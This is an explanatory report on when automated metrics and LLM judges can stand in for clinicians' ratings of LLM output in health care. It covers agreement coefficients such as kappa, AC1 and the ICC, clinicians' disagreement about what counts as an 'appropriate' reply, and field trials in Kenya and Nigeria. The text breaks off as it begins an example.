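# Hybrid human and automated evaluation of LLM systems: when automated metrics can stand in for expert judgement

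## Expert ratings, automated scores and how their agreement is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text using statistical patterns learned from very large collections of text. An LLM system is a product that runs on such a model, including its instructions (the prompt), the documents it retrieves and the tools it can call. Hospitals use LLM systems to draft answers to patients' messages, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Before a hospital relies on the output, someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Experts can rate a sample of the output, or software can score all of it. Hybrid evaluation combines the two, and the main difficulty is deciding when a software score can replace an expert's rating.

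Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because mistakes there are serious and researchers have studied LLMs heavily in that field. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Research on using one LLM to grade another is newer and growing faster. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 health care studies of this practice from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

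### Text without an answer key

Software can score a multiple-choice exam by comparing the model's answers with the answer key and counting the matches. Classification tasks, such as deciding whether a scan report mentions a fracture, are scored in much the same way, and *Clinical insights*, a review of language models in medicine, describes their metrics as well established. The same review calls the evaluation of medical conversations technically challenging and says that it often needs human assessment.

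Suppose a patient writes that she has stopped her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy, and asks whether that is all right. A good reply could be two sentences long or ten, and could open with the dizziness or with the risk of stopping. A bad reply could be entirely true and still fail to tell her to call the practice. No list of correct answers could cover all these possibilities. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, note more generally that tests with predefined answers allow objective comparison but do not fully capture whether a response fits its context. Here, "appropriateness" means an expert's judgement that a reply fits the patient and the situation in both content and manner.

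### What an expert records

An expert rating is a score or label that a qualified person gives to an output. The simplest kind is a yes/no item, such as whether the reply contains a logical error. The most common kind is the Likert scale, usually with five points, on which the rater marks how accurate or clear a reply is. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and sorted the qualities that raters judged into 17 dimensions. Raters used Likert scales for relevance, clarity and empathy, and marked reasoning errors as present or absent.

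A rubric splits the judgement of an output into written criteria, such as "names the right drug" and "says whom to call if symptoms get worse". Most rubrics are written by the researchers who use them. Among the 71 human-evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 24 used a five-point scale and 23 used a rubric that the researchers had written for that study. Only two relied on a standardised instrument alone. Studies also define the same label differently, so the reviewers had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study's definition.

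Most panels are small. In the same review, 47 of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. With so few people, each rater's habits directly affect the result. Some raters consistently score above the standard (leniency) and others consistently below it (severity). The limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of human raters. Research on LLM graders uses similarly small panels, if it uses human evaluators at all. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three.

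### Automated metrics, and why evaluators use both

An automated metric is any score that software computes, from a readability formula that counts words per sentence to a grade given by another LLM. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades outputs, usually against written criteria, and a jury is several judges whose verdicts are pooled. In this report, a communication score is a metric that concerns only the manner of a reply, such as its tone, readability, politeness or empathy. Researchers often assess manner. In *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies of LLMs in health communication and found that 48 assessed accuracy and 33 assessed readability.

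Cost is one reason to automate evaluation. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI evaluation in global health, reports that human assessment of LLM responses has cost between 5 and 10 US dollars per query in recent benchmarking work. An LLM can also answer the same question differently on each run, so rating one answer per question gives only limited evidence of how well it performs.

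Experts' time is even scarcer. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, describes a project in which clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records. This took 1,618 clinician hours, or about seven minutes per statement. In another study cited in the review, physicians took around ten minutes to rate a summary, while an LLM judge took 22 seconds.

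Automated scores are cheap and fast, so they can cover more outputs than expert ratings can. In the radiology study *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, experts gave 108 ratings for a single patient record, while LLM judges gave 1,368. A hospital with an automated metric can score every reply it sends in a month and rescore the whole set whenever a developer edits the prompt.

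LLM judges lack experts' authority. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* describes expert review as the reference standard but says it cannot keep up with the volume of output. An LLM judge applies its criteria more or less consistently at any hour. But *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of surgical patients' questions, warns that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another, so the judge may accept the mistakes that the other system tends to make.

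Many teams therefore use both. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 health care systems that look up documents before answering. Automated metrics appeared in 117 of the studies, human evaluation in 94 and LLM judges in 41, so at least 54 studies used both human evaluation and automated metrics. In a common arrangement, software scores everything and passes doubtful cases to a person, a step known as escalation. Teams can go further and use the metric as a stand-in, meaning that it replaces expert ratings for a stated purpose.

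Replacing expert ratings with an automated metric relies on the claim that the metric and the experts agree. To interpret that claim, a reader also needs to know how closely the experts agree with one another (inter-rater agreement). Zhao and colleagues found that only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluation reported it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Take 100 draft replies to patients. Two clinicians, A and B, read them all and label each one appropriate or inappropriate.

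| | B: appropriate | B: inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: appropriate | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: inappropriate | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies to which both gave the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{90 + 2}{100} = 0.92$$

The trouble with this number is that two people who never read the replies would also agree some of the time, and quite often if both say "appropriate" nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It subtracts the agreement that luck would produce, $p_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over luck:

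$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find $p_e$, kappa's formula takes each rater's own rate of using each label and multiplies the two raters' rates together. Both clinicians said "appropriate" 94% of the time, so

$$p_e = 0.94 \times 0.94 + 0.06 \times 0.06 = 0.887, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than luck, and a negative value means worse than luck.

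Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician who proposed it, has the same outer form and a different idea of luck. With two labels, let $\pi$ be the share of "appropriate" labels averaged over both raters. Then

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi) = 2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06 = 0.113, \qquad \mathrm{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} \approx 0.91$$

For $Q$ labels, the chance term becomes $\frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$, as given in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, an imaging study with three readers.

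The same 100 replies give a raw agreement of 92%, a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. The two coefficients differ because their chance terms, 0.887 for kappa and 0.113 for AC1, rest on different assumptions about how raters guess. Kappa's chance term is the agreement expected if raters labelled every reply at random, each at their own usual rates. Two lenient raters would then agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on hard cases, and took a lopsided split of labels as a sign that few cases are hard. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term can take any value between 0 and 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. AC1's chance term, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, always stays within that limit.

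### Why rare failures pull the numbers apart

The two coefficients would have been equal if the clinicians had found half the replies inappropriate. The table below keeps the eight disagreements from the example and changes only how common inappropriate replies are. The last row replaces clinician B with a scorer that approves every reply without reading it.

| Case | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
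|---|---|---|---|
| 90 both appropriate, 2 both inappropriate, 8 split | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 both appropriate, 46 both inappropriate, 8 split | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Clinician A against a scorer that approves all 100 | 94% | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The scorer in the last row cannot detect a single bad reply, yet it agrees with clinician A more often than clinician B does and has a higher AC1. Only kappa reveals the problem, so a high AC1 does not prove that a metric is good. The same pattern occurs with human raters. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, found a kappa of exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator had chosen the same category every time, while percent agreement and AC1 stayed high. The paper attributes the zero to a known defect of kappa. That explanation is reasonable if nearly all the items really were alike, but an annotator who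 chose the same category without looking at the items would also produce a kappa of zero.

Kappa has its own weakness, because its value can depend on a handful of cases. Suppose that clinician B changes one label, so that the pair now agree on three bad replies instead of two. Kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42, while AC1 rises only from 0.91 to 0.92. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 because of it. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of software that extracts reasoning from court rulings, encountered the paradox when two annotators rated the output on Likert scales. When most of the ratings are the same, according to the study, small changes can shift kappa widely, even below zero. On another measure from the same project, where the values were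 well spread, kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91.

Medical ratings are prone to this because most replies from a decent system are acceptable. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three experts labelled each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. At least two of the three agreed on 95.8% of responses, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance, was modest because the severe labels were so rare. (The 95.8% is also weaker than it sounds. Where a scale has only two levels, two raters out of three are bound to agree.)

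Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits data in which one category dominates. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) considered it unsuitable and used AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, considered kappa robust to imbalance and preferred it to F1, a standard score for classifiers. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) offers a better view, which is that the term for chance agreement is a modelling choice that nobody observes directly, so switching from kappa to AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than repairing the old one.

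The choice between kappa and AC1 can affect how a result is described. Many papers describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which the example's 0.29 is "fair" and 0.91 would be "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale was meant for kappa and is inappropriate for AC1. The choice can also change how results rank. In the personality disorder study, four pairs of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had kappas of 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and AC1 values of 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The third pair agreed better than the second by kappa but slightly worse by AC1.

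In the example, clinician B flagged only two of the six replies that clinician A flagged. For someone whose job is to catch bad replies, this is more useful to know than any of the three agreement figures. If a paper reports all four counts, readers can see this overlap and calculate any coefficient they like, which they can't do from "0.91" alone.

### Five-point scales: the ICC and correlations

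On a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5, but plain kappa counts both disagreements equally. Weighted kappa and AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered ratings, give partial credit when ratings are close. According to Li, Li and colleagues, health care studies of LLM judges commonly report kappa or the intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson or Spearman correlations for continuous scores.

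The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. An ICC near 1 means that a reply's score depends almost entirely on the reply itself. The ICC has several forms, and papers do not always specify which one they use. The "absolute agreement" form counts a rater's leniency as error, while the "consistency" form ignores it. An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel, and averaging raises it. If a single rater's ICC is 0.50, the mean of three such raters has an ICC of 0.75.

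The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two scorers order the replies. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither measures whether the scores are equal.

An automated scorer can correlate perfectly with an expert without ever giving the same rating. Suppose an expert rates four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient scorer rates each one point higher. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, but percent agreement is 0 and unweighted kappa is −0.23. The ICC is 1 in its consistency form and 0.77 in its absolute-agreement form. A hospital that sends any reply rated 4 or higher without review would send one of the four based on the expert's ratings and two based on the scorer's. The extra point makes no difference if the hospital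 only wants to know which reply is best.

Agreement can be measured on single outputs or on system averages. Case-level agreement is how closely the metric's score for each output matches an expert's. System-level agreement is how closely the metric's average scores match the experts' averages, for example whether both favour the same system after two LLM systems have each answered a few hundred questions. Errors on single replies can cancel out in an average, so a metric can rank the systems correctly and still score a large share of the replies wrongly. A correlation computed over ten systems' average scores has only ten data points, even if those averages cover thousands of replies, and a clinician can learn very little from it about any particular message.

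## What clinicians judge when they call a reply appropriate

How informative an agreement figure is depends on the question the raters answered. Clinicians rating LLM output are often asked whether a reply is "appropriate", a word researchers have used to mean several different things.

### Appropriateness and its neighbours

A reply is appropriate if its content and manner suit the patient and their situation. Judging this takes some medical knowledge and some knowledge of the patient. Accuracy is narrower, since a pharmacist can check whether a drug causes dizziness without knowing who takes it. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recommendation can also be right in principle but irrelevant in a rural clinic that doesn't stock the drug.

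*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) defines ten qualities that clinicians rate. An accurate reply is factually correct and in line with current clinical standards. A safe reply avoids harmful advice and includes the critical actions and follow-up. An empathetic reply recognises the reader's feelings and treats them with respect. A context-aware reply fits the reader's role, location, resources and circumstances. The first draft had six broader headings, one of which combined completeness with safety, and a panel of 23 experts split them up. OMNI has no item called appropriateness. A clinician who calls a reply appropriate gives a single verdict on most of these qualities, for one patient.

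A reply's usefulness depends on who will use it and for what, so a draft can save a doctor time and still be unfit to send. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison by Baxter and colleagues of AI and clinician replies to 50 negative messages from patients. Baxter's team thought the AI drafts could be helpful starting points but could also escalate an emotional exchange.

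### How studies have defined the word

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of drafted replies to patients' messages. In these studies, appropriateness can mean adequate information, suitable tone, or both. In Tailor and colleagues' ophthalmology study, the replies that experts called inappropriate mostly contained wrong recommendations or incorrect or missing information. Small and colleagues' primary care study listed "appropriate" under communication quality, next to tone and verbosity. Two papers can therefore both report that most drafts were appropriate when one assessed content and the other style.

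Tailor's team also asked experts whether the model's answers were appropriate for a patient information site and as replies to a patient's message. Depending on the subspecialty, the experts judged 56% to 100% of the answers appropriate for the site, but 54% to 90% appropriate as replies. A general statement about cataracts can be appropriate on a website without answering a particular patient's question.

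*Evaluating the Appropriateness, Consistency, and Readability of ChatGPT in Critical Care Recommendations* (Balta, Javidan and colleagues, 2024) used an early five-level scale with no criteria for the patient or the answer's tone. Two intensive care doctors scored the answers that two versions of ChatGPT gave to 50 intensive care questions. The lowest level is for answers that are grossly incorrect, harmful, or openly in conflict with guidelines or the reviewer's own recommendations. The highest is for comprehensive answers that agree with both the guidelines and the reviewer and address every critical aspect of the question. Because the criteria include the reviewer's own recommendations, two doctors who would treat a condition differently can apply the scale correctly and still give the same answer different scores.

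*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for mental health crises in which the criteria depend on the kind of crisis. A team of psychologists, practitioners, AI researchers and academics with lived experience of mental illness distinguished six kinds, including suicidal ideation, anxiety crisis and substance abuse. For each kind, they defined harmful, insufficient and exemplary support on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The same sentence can therefore score differently as a reply to a panic attack than as a reply to a threat of violence.

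Someone first has to decide which kind of crisis a message describes, and experts disagree on that too. Four experts labelled 206 messages and reached a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.55. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time.

### A reply that is correct, kind and wrong

Suppose an LLM drafts a reply to the patient who stopped her blood pressure tablets because they made her dizzy. The reply sympathises with her, explains that dizziness is a common side effect that often eases with time, and encourages her to restart the tablets and stand up slowly. The facts are right and the tone is kind, but her record shows that she is 84, fell twice last month and takes a blood thinner, so another fall could cause a serious bleed. Someone should check her blood pressure before she restarts the tablets.

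An expert who sees only her message might give this draft a 4 or a 5. An expert who also has the record would call it both inappropriate and unsafe. A reply can also be inappropriate without being unsafe. If the patient were a healthy 50-year-old who had already told the practice that standing up slowly made no difference, the draft would do her little harm, but it would still be inappropriate because it ignores what she wrote.

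Balta's scale would not catch either problem, since the questions came from textbook topics and were not about a particular patient. In the crisis study, each LLM received one message with no history, so nobody could judge the replies against facts that the message left out. OMNI handles missing facts better because its context item covers whether a reply asks for missing essential information. A clinician could therefore mark the draft down for not asking about falls, even without seeing the record. Any published appropriateness score should include a note of what the raters could see.

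### How far psychiatrists agreed

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether trained experts give mental health replies the same scores. They wrote 90 messages from imagined users, covering problems from ADHD to psychosis, and varied how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated every reply alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

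The table gives the agreement for each scale. The ICC is for a single rater, and by the study's criteria, values below 0.40 are poor. For Krippendorff's alpha, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 0.67 is a common minimum for drawing conclusions.

| What the psychiatrists rated | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
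| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improves reliability, but the ICCs still range from only 0.223 to 0.556. With all the scales pooled, the single-rater ICC is 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

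The boundaries scale measured how clearly a reply states the limits of what an LLM can do. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Rater A used scores of 3, 4 and 5. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4.

In interviews afterwards, C reported giving a high grade only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three also described different priorities. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. C put most weight on culture and stage of development. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement reflects different, legitimate views of good care rather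 than measurement error.

The boundaries ratings support that conclusion well. A steady gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, so the one here doesn't have to mean, as the paper takes it to, that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither reversed the other's ranking. A and C mostly differed in this way. A steady gap doesn't matter when a hospital only wants to compare two systems, but C's scores would help little even then because they hardly varied.

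The overall averages are a poor measure of strictness because they combine scales that run in opposite directions. Six scales run from bad to good, but the two harm scales run from little harm to much, and C gave the highest ratings on those. The paper describes A as lenient and C as strict based on their means across all eight scales, which were 4.19 and 3.64.

Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement where the stakes were higher. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their group mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal ideation and 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

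The study had three raters, chosen for their different backgrounds, so each "view of good care" belongs to one person. The raters were interviewed after scoring, and most people can give a coherent reason for scores they have already given. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for other panels to repeat it.

### Radiologists, oncologists and the OMNI pilot

Low agreement also occurs outside mental health. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied the impression, the short summary in a scan report that tells other doctors what matters. For 200 CT scans of cancer patients, the team compared the radiologist's impression with one from a custom model and one from GPT-4.1. Ten clinicians rated the impressions on three-point scales. Three independent radiologists shared 40 cases, and three oncologists shared 40, so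 the team could measure agreement within each group.

Among the radiologists, alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, 0.30 for completeness and 0.03 for correctness. Among the oncologists, it was 0.05 for clarity and −0.09 for clinical utility.

Much of that spread reflects how much the texts differed on each criterion. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, against 41 for the original radiologists' and 34 for the custom model's. The independent radiologists gave GPT-4.1's impressions 1.36 out of 3 for conciseness and the other two sets 2.72 and 2.80, a gap large enough to make agreement easy. For correctness, all three averages lay between 2.80 and 2.88, so there was almost no variation for the raters to agree on. The same effect lowers kappa when failures are rare. The alpha of 0.03 suggests that when one radiologist marked an impression down, the other was hardly more likely than usual to do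 the same, which makes it risky to rely on one reader to catch errors. Because the scores varied so little, it doesn't show that radiologists generally disagree about what is correct.

The oncologists also judged the impressions differently from the radiologists. The independent radiologists clearly preferred the original and custom impressions to GPT-4.1's. The oncologists, who have to act on the impression, had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1's text slightly clearer. Rad AI, which makes the custom model, funded the study and employs several of its authors, so the comparison between models deserves some caution. The agreement figures need less, because they are less useful for promoting the product.

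Fifteen clinicians took part in a test of OMNI on 250 outputs, including replies to health questions on Reddit, generated images and videos, and letters between doctors. Depending on the task, pairs of raters chose the same option between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree" raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%. AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

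Cornelisse and colleagues take the rise in agreement to mean that many raters differed only in the strength of their opinion. That is partly right, but merging options raises agreement even among raters who guess. Two raters who chose at random among OMNI's five options (four levels and "not applicable") would agree 20% of the time before the merger and 36% after it. On the worst task, about four in ten pairs of raters still disagreed after the merger on whether the output was good, bad or outside the scope of the question.

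### Vague scales and disagreements of principle

Some disagreement comes from the wording of the scale. On Balta's scale, a "mostly appropriate" answer may have minor omissions, while an answer that could be more complete is only "partially appropriate". Two doctors can notice the same omission and rate the answer differently. Even after practising on three sample answers, the two intensive care doctors had a weighted kappa of only 0.31.

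Raters can also interpret a scale the same way but differ in how strictly they apply it. In the crisis study, two experts scored a set of replies with the same protocol. Their scores were identical on 60% of the replies and within one point of each other on 95.3%. One expert scored higher than the other on 33% and lower on 7%, so most of the disagreement came from that expert being consistently more lenient. Training can reduce this kind of gap, and a statistician can correct for it.

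The dispute between A and C over boundaries is of a different kind. If the scale were replaced with two factual questions, whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, A and C would very probably give the same answers. They disagree about whether the statement about AI should be compulsory, and rewording will not settle that. With yes/no criteria, whoever writes the rubric decides such questions instead of the rater.

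Jafari and colleagues argue that having the raters agree on one score would not help either, because one of them would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. They also object to averaging, because if A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Both arguments are sound as far as the psychiatrists' beliefs go, but a hospital only needs a rule about disclaimers for its own replies, which it can adopt openly and ask every rater to apply, whatever their philosophy. The argument that raters disagree on principle is also weaker for correctness, where the ICC was 0.204 and the interviews revealed no comparably clear clash of rules.

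Raters also disagree because they lack information about the patient. "The same response might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another," psychiatrist B told the interviewers, adding that two raters may each imagine a different person. Two experts who share a scale and a philosophy can still disagree if one pictures an isolated teenager and the other an adult with a therapist. OMNI's instructions carry a similar risk because they ask raters to first imagine an expert reply, and 8 of the 15 clinicians were only "somewhat confident" that they could. Giving every rater the same patient record would remove at least some of this guesswork.

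### High ratings without better outcomes

Even if experts agreed perfectly, their ratings would only be predictions of what happens to patients. Two projects in Kenya show why a high rating does not prove a better outcome.

Mwaniki and colleagues had five LLMs and 51 Kenyan doctors give advice on 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written from their own practice. Six family physicians rated the advice without knowing its source. The LLMs scored higher in 9 of 11 areas. For agreement with guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5, while the LLMs' averages ranged from 4.25 to 4.72. For avoiding critical omissions, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the LLMs' averages ranged from 4.16 to 4.68.

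However, the doctors and the LLMs were doing different tasks. The doctors, more than half of whom had under a year's experience, wrote by hand as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words long. The researchers told the LLMs to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and the LLMs' median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can include more of what a rater might look for. Agreement between raters was also weak, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55.

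Several of the same researchers ran a randomised trial with real patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The model processed the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

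Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. From those counts, the odds of failure were slightly higher with the LLM:

$$\frac{102/4{,}591}{94/4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

Yet the paper reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the LLM. This figure comes from a logistic regression that gives each clinical officer and each of the 16 clinics a separate baseline failure rate, so in effect it relies on comparisons between patients at the same clinic.

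The reversal probably happened because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The researchers had randomised officers, not patients, and the Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the LLM group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If clinics with many LLM patients also had higher failure rates, the raw totals would make the LLM look worse than it was.

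| | With LLM | Without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with high failure rates | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with low failure rates | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The LLM group does better at each clinic but worse overall, so the adjustment is reasonable. It doesn't make the trial a success, though, because the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, which includes the possibility of no effect.

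Physicians on the expert panel saw a clearer benefit. They reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the appropriateness of the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in the LLM group (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). The odds ratio for diagnosis was similar, at 1.74.

Several things could explain why better-rated plans did not lead to measurably fewer failures. The panel worked from the written record, and the software let officers copy the LLM's suggestions into it, so a note could improve more than the care did. Officers also ignored much of the advice. Among 1,000 consultations with a red alert, the panel judged the LLM's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, but officers followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit, since the researchers had planned it to detect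 a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The result therefore leaves open how well appropriateness ratings predict outcomes. If the effect on treatment failure were as large as the effect on the ratings (an odds ratio of 1.71), its odds ratio would be about 0.58 (1 divided by 1.71). The trial's interval includes both no effect and, just inside its limit, an effect of that size.

### Raters who had examined the patient

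*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that separated what an expert can learn by reading the notes from what an expert learns by meeting the patient. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback, in random order and without labels. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment, so the study compares judgements and test results rather than health outcomes.

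In response to the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported in 95% of encounters that the LLM helped them give better care. The physicians who had examined the patients judged about 64% of the original plans to be less than completely appropriate, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Missing medications became less common by 2.5 points, while tests of little clinical use became more common.

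Academic physicians then reviewed 59 of the patients on paper, without ever having met them. They had both of the health worker's plans, the treating physician's notes and the test results. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of plans with each problem after the LLM's feedback.

| Problem with the plan | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
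| Not completely appropriate | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All three changes are statistically significant for the academic reviewers, but none is for the treating physicians. With only 59 patients, the treating physicians' figures are imprecise, and their −3.6 is consistent with anything from an improvement of about 13 points to a worsening of about 6. The subset was also unusual, because the researchers had picked patients whose original plans the treating physician rated very harmful, or whose harm rating from that physician changed a lot after the feedback. The near-zero result across the larger sample of 450 patients is firmer evidence.

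Most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the treating physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. If so, only the treating physicians were rating whether the plan suited the particular patient, rather than patients with high blood pressure in general.

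Laboratory tests provided a partial check independent of opinion. After the LLM's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not catch significantly more patients with these conditions. These results fit the treating physicians' modest view of the feedback, but do not resolve the question about blood pressure.

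### Patients' own ratings

Patients and clinicians judge replies by different standards. In a study by Kim and colleagues that Hu and colleagues describe, six clinicians rated the empathy and information quality of replies to 59 patient messages, and 30 laypeople rated how satisfied they would be with the replies. The clinicians did not necessarily give high ratings to the replies that satisfied the laypeople. Reply length was associated with satisfaction when a clinician had written the reply, but not when an AI had.

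The two groups sometimes agree. In a dermatology study by Reynolds and colleagues, physicians and non-physicians both preferred the physicians' replies to ChatGPT's in most cases. The Kenyan trial is less informative on this point because the patients never saw the LLM's text. Satisfaction was the same in both groups of patients, but they were rating the whole visit.

Laypeople's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Robinson and colleagues showed five volunteers answers to questions about enlarged prostates, and the volunteers rated answers labelled as human higher for empathy than those labelled as chatbot. Cavalier and colleagues found a milder effect among 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, who preferred the AI-drafted replies but were slightly less satisfied when told AI was involved. A hospital that plans to disclose its use of AI should therefore include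 the disclosure when it collects patients' ratings.

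## What each kind of automated metric computes

Automated metrics differ mainly in how much of a clinician's information about medicine and the patient they can use. The simplest metrics use only the reply. Others compare the reply with a reference answer, usually written by an expert, or with a source such as a guideline. An LLM judge can use all of these as well as the patient's record. A metric can't detect a fault that depends on information outside its input.

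Suppose a caller tells an emergency line that his father is unconscious, breathing and vomiting, and an LLM system drafts two replies:

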